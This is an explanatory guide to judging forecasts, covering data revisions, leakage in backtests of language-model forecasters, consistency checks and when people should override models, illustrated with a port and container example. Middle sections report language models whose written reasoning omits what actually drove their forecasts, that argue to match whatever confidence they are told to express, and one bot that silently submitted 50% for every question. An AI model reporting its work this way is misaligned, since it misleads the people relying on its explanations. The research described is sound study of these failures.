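The same thing would happen if the company trained a model on the port's final figures. In a backtest, the model would be given the final figure for July to September, so it would always be right about whether the figure exceeded 1,000. In October it would be given the first count instead, use it as if it were final, and produce probabilities that are too low, quarter after quarter. The company could avoid this by saving every figure with its date on the day it appears, and by training and testing the model on first releases, which are what it will receive in use.

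Old data can also get into a forecast without any revision. One developer in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* says many of their bot's mistakes came from missing the latest value of the relevant number or underestimating how much it varies. If a question is about next Friday's oil price and the newest price in the bot's notes is three weeks old, the forecast will be close to that old price and far too confident. The bot's reasoning may still read well, so each important number should have its date beside it.

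### Missing and selected cases

The port's count might be missing a whole terminal whose computers were down in September. The average revision of 8% corrects for ordinary late forms but not for a missing terminal. Missing cases distort the data most when they differ from the ones on file. For instance, if late forms come mostly from small agents with small ships, the early data will overstate the average size of a ship.

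Leaving hard cases out of the test data can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model was probably more accurate in the study than it would be in a clinic. Testing a model of container delays only on shipments with complete paperwork creates the same problem if shipments with messy paperwork are delayed more often. A model tested this way may do well in testing but badly on the cases people wanted help with.

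A model can also do well in one place and badly in another because the cases differ. Independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Its average performance nationally would therefore have been of little use to a cancer hospital. The 2026 validation of the second version still found large differences between institutions and recommends that each one test the model on its own patients. A company that buys a delay model trained on other ports should likewise test it on its own ports before relying on it.

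Sometimes the forecast itself is missing. One bot in the survey used up its daily budget after about four questions, and from then on its program submitted 50% for everything without warning. Nobody could have told from a single 50% that it meant "no answer", but a long run of identical forecasts should make anyone suspicious.

### Whether the past resembles the present

A model's forecasts depend on a relationship in past data continuing to hold. Google Flu Trends is the best-known case in which it did not. The system used the frequency of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google designed it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically took two weeks to arrive. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure (Lazer,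 Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014).

Google Flu Trends had a weakness from the beginning. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by luck, and others because they follow the same seasons as flu. The engineers even had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. A system that partly detects winter works well until flu arrives at another time of year, and the original version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

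Google then updated the model, but it also kept changing its search engine. It reported in 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 that it had started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches even when flu itself had not increased. Lazer and colleagues consider these changes a more likely cause of the error than the usual explanation, media panic, because the model had performed adequately during earlier panics and its overestimates lasted for more than two years. They could not confirm this by rebuilding the model because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

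The problem with Google's flu estimates was visible long before it made headlines. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A good forecast's errors should fall in both directions, so a long run of errors on one side suggests that a relationship has changed or that somebody is using the wrong version of the data. A much simpler method, projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward, had an average error more than a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two sources and correcting for recent errors more than halved Google's error. The searches contained information about flu, but nobody should have relied on Google's estimates alone.

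For the port, the manager should ask whether anything has changed how agents file their forms. If a new online system started in July, fewer forms may now arrive late, and the 8% from earlier quarters may be too high. Changed conditions can justify overriding a model, but here she can correct the input and run the calculation again.

### Whether the question is still open

An event may already have happened, or the authority that decides it may have just announced the result. A forecast made without that news will look too cautious, such as one that gives a ship a 70% chance of arriving when it has already docked. The company can avoid this by checking for a result immediately before it acts on the forecast.

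Bots also make the opposite mistake and treat an open question as settled. Suppose a question published in October is whether a port will close before 31 December. A bot that finds a report of a closure in March may answer 99%, although only closures from October onwards count. Metaculus expects forecasters to assume that the event has not happened yet, and one developer in the survey lost 90 points because their bot did not assume this. Another developer traced their bot's worst result, almost twice as bad as its second worst, to a question worded "before" a certain date. The typical sign of this error is a probability close to 0% or 100% that rests on a single old report.

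### How answers leak into a test

The errors described so far make forecasts worse, which eventually shows in their scores. Leakage is harder to notice because it improves the scores. It occurs when a model's training or test data contain information that would not have been available when the forecast was due.

Suppose the company wants to predict late shipments and has records of 5,000 past shipments. It would usually train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. If the records include a column for penalties that carriers paid for lateness, the model will learn that a penalty means a late shipment. It will score very well on the test shipments, because their penalties are also on file. But when it has to forecast a shipment that is still at sea, that column is empty and the model loses its accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a real case in which the inputs to a model for predicting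 high blood pressure included whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.

Preparing the data can cause other leaks. If some transit times are missing and an analyst fills the gaps with estimates based on all 5,000 shipments, information from the test shipments gets into the training data. The same happens if the analyst chooses inputs by how well they work on the whole file, or if duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting the shipments at random can also let the model train on December's shipments and be tested on June's, although in real use it would never have the later data.

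Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. By 2022 they had found reviews from 17 scientific fields that documented such errors in a total of 329 papers. They regard this count as a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. The count doesn't show what share of all machine-learning studies is affected, because they did not sample studies systematically.

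Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses behind four papers on civil war from leading political science journals. Each paper had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three had errors in how missing values were filled in, and one used inputs that were stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a company that hears that an expensive model far outperforms a simple formula should ask to see the data and code, or test the model and the formula on shipments still under way.

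### Leaks in language-model backtests

With a language model, the answer can leak into the forecast in more ways. Xu and colleagues distinguish between "feature leakage", in which the material supplied to the model contains information from after the forecast date, and "parametric leakage", in which the model learned the outcome in training. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can also reveal the answer, even before the model searches for anything.

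A backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved "no". A model given the test date can deduce this without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. If a tenth of the questions reveal their answers this way, a forecaster whose Brier score would otherwise be 0.20 can reach 0.18 without any extra skill. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

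Questions that a program writes from news reports after the event have a related flaw. Their details can give away the answer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset correctly.

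Searches can also leak later news despite a date limit, as in the question about Alphabet's share price. Websites update pages without changing the date, and an old article may have new headlines or comments beside it. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. They found a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which was not announced until October.

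Even correctly dated pages can reveal what happened later, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the period before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events caused this ranking, but they can't prove it. Filtering out suspicious articles with a second model helps only partly, because the model misses some and may also remove articles that pointed to the wrong outcome and would have misled a forecaster who didn't know the result. It is safer to search an archive saved at the time or a few news sources with reliable dates, although the forecasting model may then find less.

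Finally, the outcome may have been in the model's training data. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date on which that data supposedly ends, as a guide for users, but they do not guarantee it. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions.

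Paleka and colleagues say only that nobody can be sure whether the published results would be worse without these leaks. One developer surveyed in spring 2026 warns that backtest scores look far better than live ones because searches leak the answer. Alur and colleagues built a program to detect leaks in their own backtests, but they also tested their system on prediction markets that were still open. Backtests are still useful for quickly comparing two versions of the same system.

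### Dividing the work and ranking the inputs

Software should do the repetitive checks, because people get bored with them and skip them. It can reject values outside the normal range, find duplicates, compare dates, save each version of the data and raise an alarm when eight errors in a row are in the same direction. A person who knows the field is better at deciding whether the data mean what the forecast requires. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that only such knowledge can settle whether a model should have access to a particular input, and they leave that judgement to researchers in each field. The manager knows that carriers pay penalties after the ship is late, and she can phone the port to ask why a terminal is missing from the data.

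A language model can read forty pages of surcharge rules in a minute and point to the sentence about the final figure. But it may misread a source or invent one, so a person should open the source for any fact that could change the decision.

Nobody has time to check every input equally carefully. To find the ones that matter, the company can change each input in turn to another plausible value, keep the rest the same and see how far the forecast moves. Here are the results for the port, starting from the 66% forecast.

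| What changes | Chance of a surcharge | Move the shipments? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | Yes |
| The rule uses the first count | 0% | No |
| The average revision is 4%, not 8% | 28% | No |
| The average revision is 12%, not 8% | 92% | Yes |
| The count lacks a terminal with 30 arrivals | 90% | Yes |
| The count includes 10 arrivals twice | 55% | Yes |
| The error is 6%, not 4% | 61% | Yes |

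The wording of the rule is the first thing to check, because it affects the forecast most and takes only a few minutes. The average revision is next, but the manager does not need to know it exactly, because the chance stays above the break-even point of 40% as long as the revision is more than about 5.4%. Spending a week refining the error estimate would hardly affect the forecast and would not change the decision.

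The company can use the same method with a language-model forecaster by removing one article or correcting one figure and asking for a new forecast. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the company should compare the averages of several runs with and without the change. If removing a single article lowers the average forecast from 70% to 45%, the company should read that article first.

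## Testing whether a fluent answer rests on knowledge

A language-model forecaster, unlike a statistical model, gives reasons along with its number. Suppose the company asks one whether the late container will arrive by the 31st. Its forecast is 62%, with three well-written paragraphs about the carrier making up lost time, the port clearing its backlog and the calm weather ahead. Waiting is cheaper if the probability is above 60%, so the company would wait if it relied on this forecast. The paragraphs read as if somebody who knows the route wrote them, but that should count for very little until the manager has checked some of their claims.

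### Why good prose is weak evidence

A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, which rewards sentences that a knowledgeable person might have written. Developers then usually train it on people's choices between rival answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that this second step may teach models to sound more convincing than they should, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They did not test this hypothesis.

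Developers also train many recent models on questions whose answers a program can check. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence earns the same reward as one stated with 55%, so this training can improve the answers while making the stated confidence less reliable. Some researchers add a Brier score to the reward to prevent this. A company buying a forecasting system can ask whether the vendor trained or corrected the system's probabilities against real outcomes.

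A model can also give reasons to match whatever level of confidence it is told to express. For one of their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. The right answer is that the carts then have the same velocity. When they told the model to sound sure of this answer, it wrote that carts stuck together must share a velocity. When they told it to sound unsure of the same answer, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

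The manager can try something similar by opening a new session and asking for the strongest argument that the ship will be late. She may get three equally good paragraphs about the carrier's late departure, the December delays and the queue outside the port. All the facts in both versions may be true, but the forecast depends on how much weight each fact deserves, which the prose rarely shows.

### What readers learn from an explanation

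Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. Their 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

AUC here measures how well each set of estimates separates right answers from wrong ones, and guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

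Another experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Participants who thought they knew a topic well did not judge answers about it significantly better than other participants did.

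Words such as "I am not sure" were more useful. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at recognising doubtful answers. They still did not get more of the exam questions right, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A logistics manager might know enough to make more use of such a warning. These were older models answering questions with known answers, so the numbers may not apply to forecasts in 2026, but people reading a forecast have the same difficulty telling which answers are doubtful.

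### Forecasts that rest on something else

An answer can be right for reasons other than the ones it gives. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable, and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose experts apply explicit standards. The models saw each site's home page and often agreed with the experts, especially about unreliable sites. When the researchers gave them only the web addresses, Gemini's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The paper calls the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking "epistemia".

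A newspaper's reputation is real information, so a model can reasonably use it, and a human expert would recognise many of the names too. But a model that relies on reputation will go wrong when a site has changed hands, however carefully it seems to discuss the home page. Likewise, the 62% may come mostly from a general impression of container shipping, even though the paragraphs discuss this particular carrier.

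Sarfati and colleagues looked for this problem in forecasts. They gave questions and news articles to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting, and then removed the articles one at a time. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change. When they inserted made-up evidence instead, the reasoning omitted its influence in only 2.9% of cases. They also made a larger version of the model answer before reasoning. Its forecasts were already largely fixed, and the reasoning that followed improved accuracy only slightly. The study comes from the company that makes the forecaster and from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

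Xu and colleagues add that an agent's conclusion may not follow from its own steps, which is hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet. The model's account of what mattered may therefore be incomplete. Removing articles one at a time is a better way to find out which ones the 62% depends on.

### Stated confidence

A model's output may also include a confidence rating, which is different from the forecast itself. For a coin toss, a model can forecast a 50% chance of heads with complete confidence in that number. If the container forecast reads "62%, high confidence", the manager needs to know whether "high confidence" is any indication that the 62% is reliable.

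The evidence from football is fairly encouraging. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on real matches. Their probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win broadly matched how often each happened, with no consistent bias. The researchers also grouped each model's forecasts from least to most confident, using the model's stated confidence. The outcome the model considered most likely came true in 49.8% of matches in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident. Part of this gap probably arises because some matches have an obvious favourite, which the probabilities would already show. The confidence ratings were also not calibrated probabilities of being right.

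Sarfati and colleagues put 296 questions to Eternis-Forecaster 8B ten times at each of ten levels of randomness. The model's answers were stable, but it was overconfident in them. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity produced much better calibrated estimates. This agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' findings on internal confidence, but it is little help to users of commercial chatbots, who usually cannot access that activity.

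Alur and colleagues found the opposite error in their forecasts, which were too close to 50%. No single correction will therefore suit every system. Taking ten points off every confident forecast, for example, would make some forecasts worse. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a language model's raw confidence often needs explicit correction. The company can work out a correction only by comparing its own system's forecasts with what happens. Tiwari and colleagues also found past accuracy a better guide than stated confidence.

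Asking a second model may add less than it seems to. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports four agents' predictions for 104 matches. All four got the same eight matches wrong, having backed the favourite each time. Backing a favourite that loses is not necessarily bad forecasting, but agents that make the same picks do not provide four independent pieces of evidence. The agents also judged their own work unreliably. When shown their wrong picks afterwards, they rated them as incorrect between 36% and 86% of the time, depending on the agent.

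### Checking the sources and the base rate

The manager should start with the claim that would change the forecast most if it were false, which here is that the port has nearly cleared its backlog. She should open the cited page and check that it is recent and makes this claim about this port. The article may say only that the port authority hopes to clear the backlog by the end of the month, which is a reason to expect a later arrival. If three cited articles repeat one press release from the port, they count as one source.

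A working link is not enough to show that an answer rests on knowledge. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds, found that plausible-looking citations were among the features that hid deeper errors.

Next, she should ask the model for the base rate and the cases behind it. "Ships on this route usually arrive on time" is too vague to check. A useful answer lists which sailings the model counted, how many arrived on time and where the records are. If the model reports that 130 of 200 sailings arrived on time, she can check a dozen of them against the company's own files. She should treat the rate as a guess if the model cannot list any cases.

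The count also helps in judging how far to trust the rate. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for the 65% from 200 sailings, and about 11 points for the 45% from the 20 sailings in December. The December record is a reason to doubt the 62%, but 20 sailings are too few to rule it out.

It is reasonable to expect a good system to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates. *Telling the Future* describes this ability as AI's main advantage over people. In one of its examples, an agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

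### Asking again

The manager should then put the same question to the model in several new sessions. If she asks again in the same conversation, the model's input will include its first answer, which it may repeat. Suppose five sessions give 55%, 58%, 62%, 65% and 70%. The average is 62%, but the answers have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the average has a standard error of almost 3. The company cannot tell from these runs whether the model's typical answer is above or below the break-even point of 60%.

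She should also change the wording, for instance by asking whether the container will be in port by midnight on the 31st. If the average changes by much more than the usual variation, the model has probably interpreted one of the questions differently. Stable answers show only that the model is consistent, and a consistent model can still be overconfident, as the Eternis forecaster was.

Asking the model related questions is a harder test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put logically connected questions to a model separately and measure how far its answers break the rules of probability. A company can do this on the day of the forecast, without waiting for the outcome. Here are four of their ten checks, applied to the container.

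| Check | Further questions, each in a new session | What the answers should satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Other words | Will it be in port by midnight on the 31st? | The probability stays the same |
| Opposite event | Will it fail to arrive by the 31st? | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
| Nested event | Will it arrive by a week after the 31st? | The probability is at least as high as for the 31st |
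| Condition | Will the crane drivers strike? If they do, will it be late? Will there be both a strike and a late arrival? | The first probability times the second equals the third |

For the condition check, suppose the model gives a 20% chance of a strike and a 90% chance of a late arrival if there is a strike. The chance of a strike and a late arrival together must then be 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. If the model gives 30% for that combination, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

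A model can pass the nested check and still give an implausible forecast, such as a 62% chance that a ship arrives by the 31st and the same chance that it arrives by a week later. Ships that narrowly miss a deadline often arrive within days, so the identical numbers suggest that the date did not affect the model's forecast.

To measure how serious a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. Imagine that the model will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the container arrives on time for 62 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for 51 cents. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.13 and pays out exactly $1, so they make 13 cents whatever happens. The measure in the paper uses a slightly different betting scheme, in which the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *b*, the guaranteed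 profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

This is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a result of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a result of about 0.01.

The language models of 2024 often failed by this standard. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the opposite-event check on 58% of pairs made from prediction-platform questions and 52% of pairs made from news stories. It failed the rewording check about as often, and the nested check on 27% and 18%, respectively. Telling the Future reports that current agents still sometimes misapply probability but understand that probabilities add up to 100%. A model that can see its first answer can therefore get the second by subtraction, which is another reason to use new sessions.

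Asking the opposite question can also reveal whether a model tends to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the topic. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was right on 63.5% of yes-or-no items but only 39.7% of altered versions of them. After a correction for its tendency to answer "yes", its accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as guessing. None of the six models tested scored above 52% after the correction.

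### When the answers add up to 113%

Suppose the manager gets 62% for arrival by the 31st and 51% for the opposite. The formula gives this contradiction a score of about 0.017, which is a clear failure. The contradiction also affects the decision, because the second answer implies a 49% chance of arriving on time. The company should wait if the chance is 62% but book the flight if it is 49%.

Before she concludes much from the 113% total, she should ask both questions several more times. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the sum of two has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and it will be at least 13 points away from 100% by chance about one time in eight. If the averages of five answers to each question still add up to 113%, chance is an unlikely explanation.

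The simplest fix is to rescale the numbers so that they add up to 100%. That gives 62 / 113, or about 55%, for an on-time arrival, which is high enough for the company to book the flight. Averaging the 62% with the implied 49% gives almost the same figure.

Whether 55% is a sensible forecast depends on what caused the contradiction. If the model leans towards "yes" on every question, both numbers are too high by a similar amount, and rescaling corrects for that. If it misread the second question as asking about a delay at any port on the voyage, the manager should discard the 51% and keep the 62%. If the second search found a strike notice that the first one missed, the 49% is better informed, and she should give the model both sets of articles and ask again. Comparing the two explanations is the quickest way to find out which of these happened.

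Rescaling also cannot remove an error that both answers share. If the true chance lies halfway between 49% and 62%, each answer is off by 6.5 points, which adds only 0.065² = 0.004 to the expected Brier score. If neither search found the strike notice and the true chance is 20%, the rescaled forecast of 55% adds (0.55 − 0.20)² = 0.12, about thirty times as much. A model that answered 55% and 45% from the start would have this same error and still pass the test.

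### What a coherent answer does not prove

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything will pass the rewording and opposite-event checks. They also built a program that forced a model's answers to agree with one another. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program used, but the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

Some checks identify good forecasters better than others. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues compared, failures on the condition check correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 on prediction-platform questions and 0.71 on questions from news stories. For the opposite-event check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The comparison included only a few models, and part of any correlation exists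 because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. If the manager has time for only one set of related questions, the condition check is probably the best choice.

A model's forecast can be poor even when every article it cites is genuine and every quotation is correct, because it may never have found the article containing the most important fact.

We also believe people because of how they write and speak. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of scientific peer review in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added no information. Loru and colleagues asked 50 people without expert training to judge news sites by following the same steps as an AI agent. Their verdicts did not meaningfully agree with NewsGuard's. They gave more weight than the agent did to tone and professional writing, and they rarely considered whether a site disclosed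 its owners. The test was small, with only 27 sites in the main comparison, but it gives no reason to exempt the manager from the same checks. She should count her past cases too. The opposite-event check works less well on her because she remembers her first answer, but the company can put the two versions of the question to different colleagues.

The company should still ask for reasons along with the number. Telling the Future argues that a probability alone is hard to use, because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. Explanations also contain claims that people can check, even when they don't fully describe how the model reached its forecast. If the model had given only "62%", the manager would not have known that its forecast depended on the port clearing its backlog, and she would have had no reason to open the article or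 phone the port.

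## Deciding when to override the model

Suppose the manager has checked the data and opened the cited articles, and she still thinks the model's 70% chance of an on-time arrival is too high. If she overrides it and gives "common sense" as her reason, her colleagues can't tell whether her reason is good, because people use that phrase to mean several things.

A forecaster who doubts the model's 70% forecast may have a decisive fact that nobody gave the model, such as a port agent's warning that the crane drivers are about to walk out. She may have found an error in the model's inputs, such as a departure date that is a week too early. She may think conditions now differ from those in the model's past data, for instance because a canal on the route has closed for the first time in decades. Or she may have only a general feeling that 70% is wrong.

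### What a person can add

Common sense consists partly of facts so obvious that nobody records them. For example, a ship can't unload its containers without cranes, but a formula built on sailing dates and carriers has no input for cranes. *Human judgment* describes a second kind of knowledge, which is hard to put into numbers, such as a salesperson's impression of a customer's mood.

People can also notice that two facts matter together. A public holiday or a full container yard may hardly delay a ship on its own, but both together could delay it by a week. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a few hundred sailings are too few to estimate the effects of all these combinations reliably. If the manager has spotted a combination that matters, she should tell whoever maintains the model, because it will come up again.

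Common sense is also good for catching absurd outputs. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions a textbook that automatic pricing programs offered for $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Any shopkeeper would have stopped those sales at once. But seeing that a price is absurd is much easier than working out the right one. If the model gives a 3% chance of on-time arrival on a route where most ships are on time, the manager should look for the fault before she substitutes her own number.

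When she finds a faulty input, she should correct it and run the model again, as she did with the port's first count of 940. An override would only be her guess at the corrected result. Letting people overrule a number that looks wrong is still useful, because they can sometimes detect a fault without knowing its cause. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors studied a child-abuse hotline where staff saw a computer's risk score for each call, and a glitch made some of the scores wrong. The staff's decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but they followed it less often when the displayed score was wrong. Presumably some of them noticed that the score did not fit the other information they had about the case.

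### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book found that formulas usually matched or beat professionals, but it also contains the classic argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. Psychologists have since used the term "broken-leg case" for a situation in which a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model does not take into account.

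The broken leg is easy to verify, nearly settles the question by itself, and is too rare for data from past evenings to have captured its effect. Most facts people cite against a model are much weaker evidence. If the manager points out that the ship has a new captain, some of the last 200 sailings surely had new captains too, so the 65% base rate already includes whatever delays they caused. She would need evidence that new captains are late far more often than others. Almost every shipment has something unusual about it, so anyone looking for a reason to make an exception will usually find one.

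In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which professionals saw a formula's conclusion and could change it. The professionals usually ended up less accurate than the formula alone, because they saw too many exceptions and their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. The paper allowed that people might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

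Unlike Meehl's sociologist, the manager can tell a language-model forecaster about the crane drivers and see how far its average forecast moves. If the forecast falls to around 20%, she no longer needs to override it. If it barely moves, she should read the model's reasons before lowering the forecast herself. The model may already have found a report about the strike, in which case lowering the forecast again would count the same fact twice.

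Facts about a shipment are also less certain than a broken leg. Say the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is right. She puts the chance of an on-time arrival at 10% if the drivers walk out, and leaves it at the model's 70% if they don't. Her forecast should then be

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%

This calculation keeps her from going straight to 10% just because the news is alarming. It also shows that waiting is cheaper only if the forecast is above 60%, and the forecast drops below that once she gives the walkout more than a one-in-six chance. Overriding the model can therefore be worthwhile even when the claim behind the override is probably false.

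### How often an override has to be right

Suppose the company also forecasts weekly demand for a part. On average, a justified override brings the forecast 30 units closer to the actual demand, and an unjustified one moves it 10 units further away. If *p* is the share of overrides that are justified, the average gain from an override is

30*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%. For other numbers, the break-even share is the cost of an unjustified override divided by the sum of that cost and the saving from a justified one.

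A planner can therefore be wrong most of the time and still improve the forecasts, as long as the successes are large enough. But unnecessary changes can easily cancel those gains. If a planner makes ten justified overrides in a year, which remove 300 units of error, and forty unnecessary ones, which add 400, the company would have done better to ban overrides, even though the ten successes will be much easier to remember than the forty small losses.

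### What happened when companies let people adjust

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) draws on the largest set of company data, 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. In each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and then people from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to review it. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, and a company that changes 92% is clearly not limiting its changes to exceptional cases. The retailer, which forecast every week, changed 8% in one group of products and 14% in another.

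According to *Human judgment*, the adjustments in these four companies improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while the more common small ones tended to do harm. The textbook suggests that large changes usually followed from something real that the software did not include, such as a promotion, and that small ones came from office politics and distrust of the software. On that reading, large adjustments helped because they usually had a good reason behind them, and doubling a baseless adjustment would make the forecast worse.

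*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction. It attributes this to optimism. The planners also made larger adjustments when they raised a forecast. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20% and the median cut was 14%. A minority of very large increases pulled the average increase up to 57.5%, compared with 21.7% for cuts.

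Many small adjustments are probably not based on any information. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed statistical forecasts even though they had no extra knowledge, partly because they saw patterns in random ups and downs. In one experiment, people kept doing this even though a display showed that their changes were costing them money.

An override can also benefit the person who makes it. *Human judgment* describes salespeople who lower a forecast to make their sales target easier to beat, and others who raise it so that the factory will make plenty of stock. If the logistics manager gets the blame for a stopped production line but not for the cost of air freight, she has a reason to favour low forecasts, even if she doesn't notice it.

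Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested what happened when merchants at two car parts retailers could overrule a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. That makes sense if the tool had years of reliable sales data on the older products, while the merchants could see a new product catching on before the data showed it.

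In the second case, managers decided which parts each shop should stock. A typical shop had room for about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts, and a model recommended the ones most likely to sell. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, in FM magazine, reports the results for one product category. Managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in 10% they accepted its recommendation when they could possibly have improved on it.

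These figures imply that only about 10 of every 48 overrides (21%) were justified. With the savings and costs in the demand example, overriding would then cost slightly more than it saved. The figures also imply that about 20 of every 100 recommendations needed an override, including the ten that the managers missed. The managers overrode half of those 20 and 38 of the other 80 (48%), so they would have done about as well by picking recommendations at random. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded, and they depend on the researchers' view of which overrides were justified.

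The researchers are more positive, reporting that managers improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide. Managers also overrode the model slightly more often in those cases. For example, the odds of an override were 10% higher for a new part than for a five-year-old one.

The same study shows how outside pressure can affect overrides. Some of the shops belonged to the company and others to independent owners, who worried about cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both. But for company shops, only 7% of the overrides removed a part that the model had recommended, compared with 37% for independent shops. Many of the removed parts would probably have sold. A company should therefore also compare how often overrides add and remove parts, because the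 number of overrides alone would not have revealed the problem.

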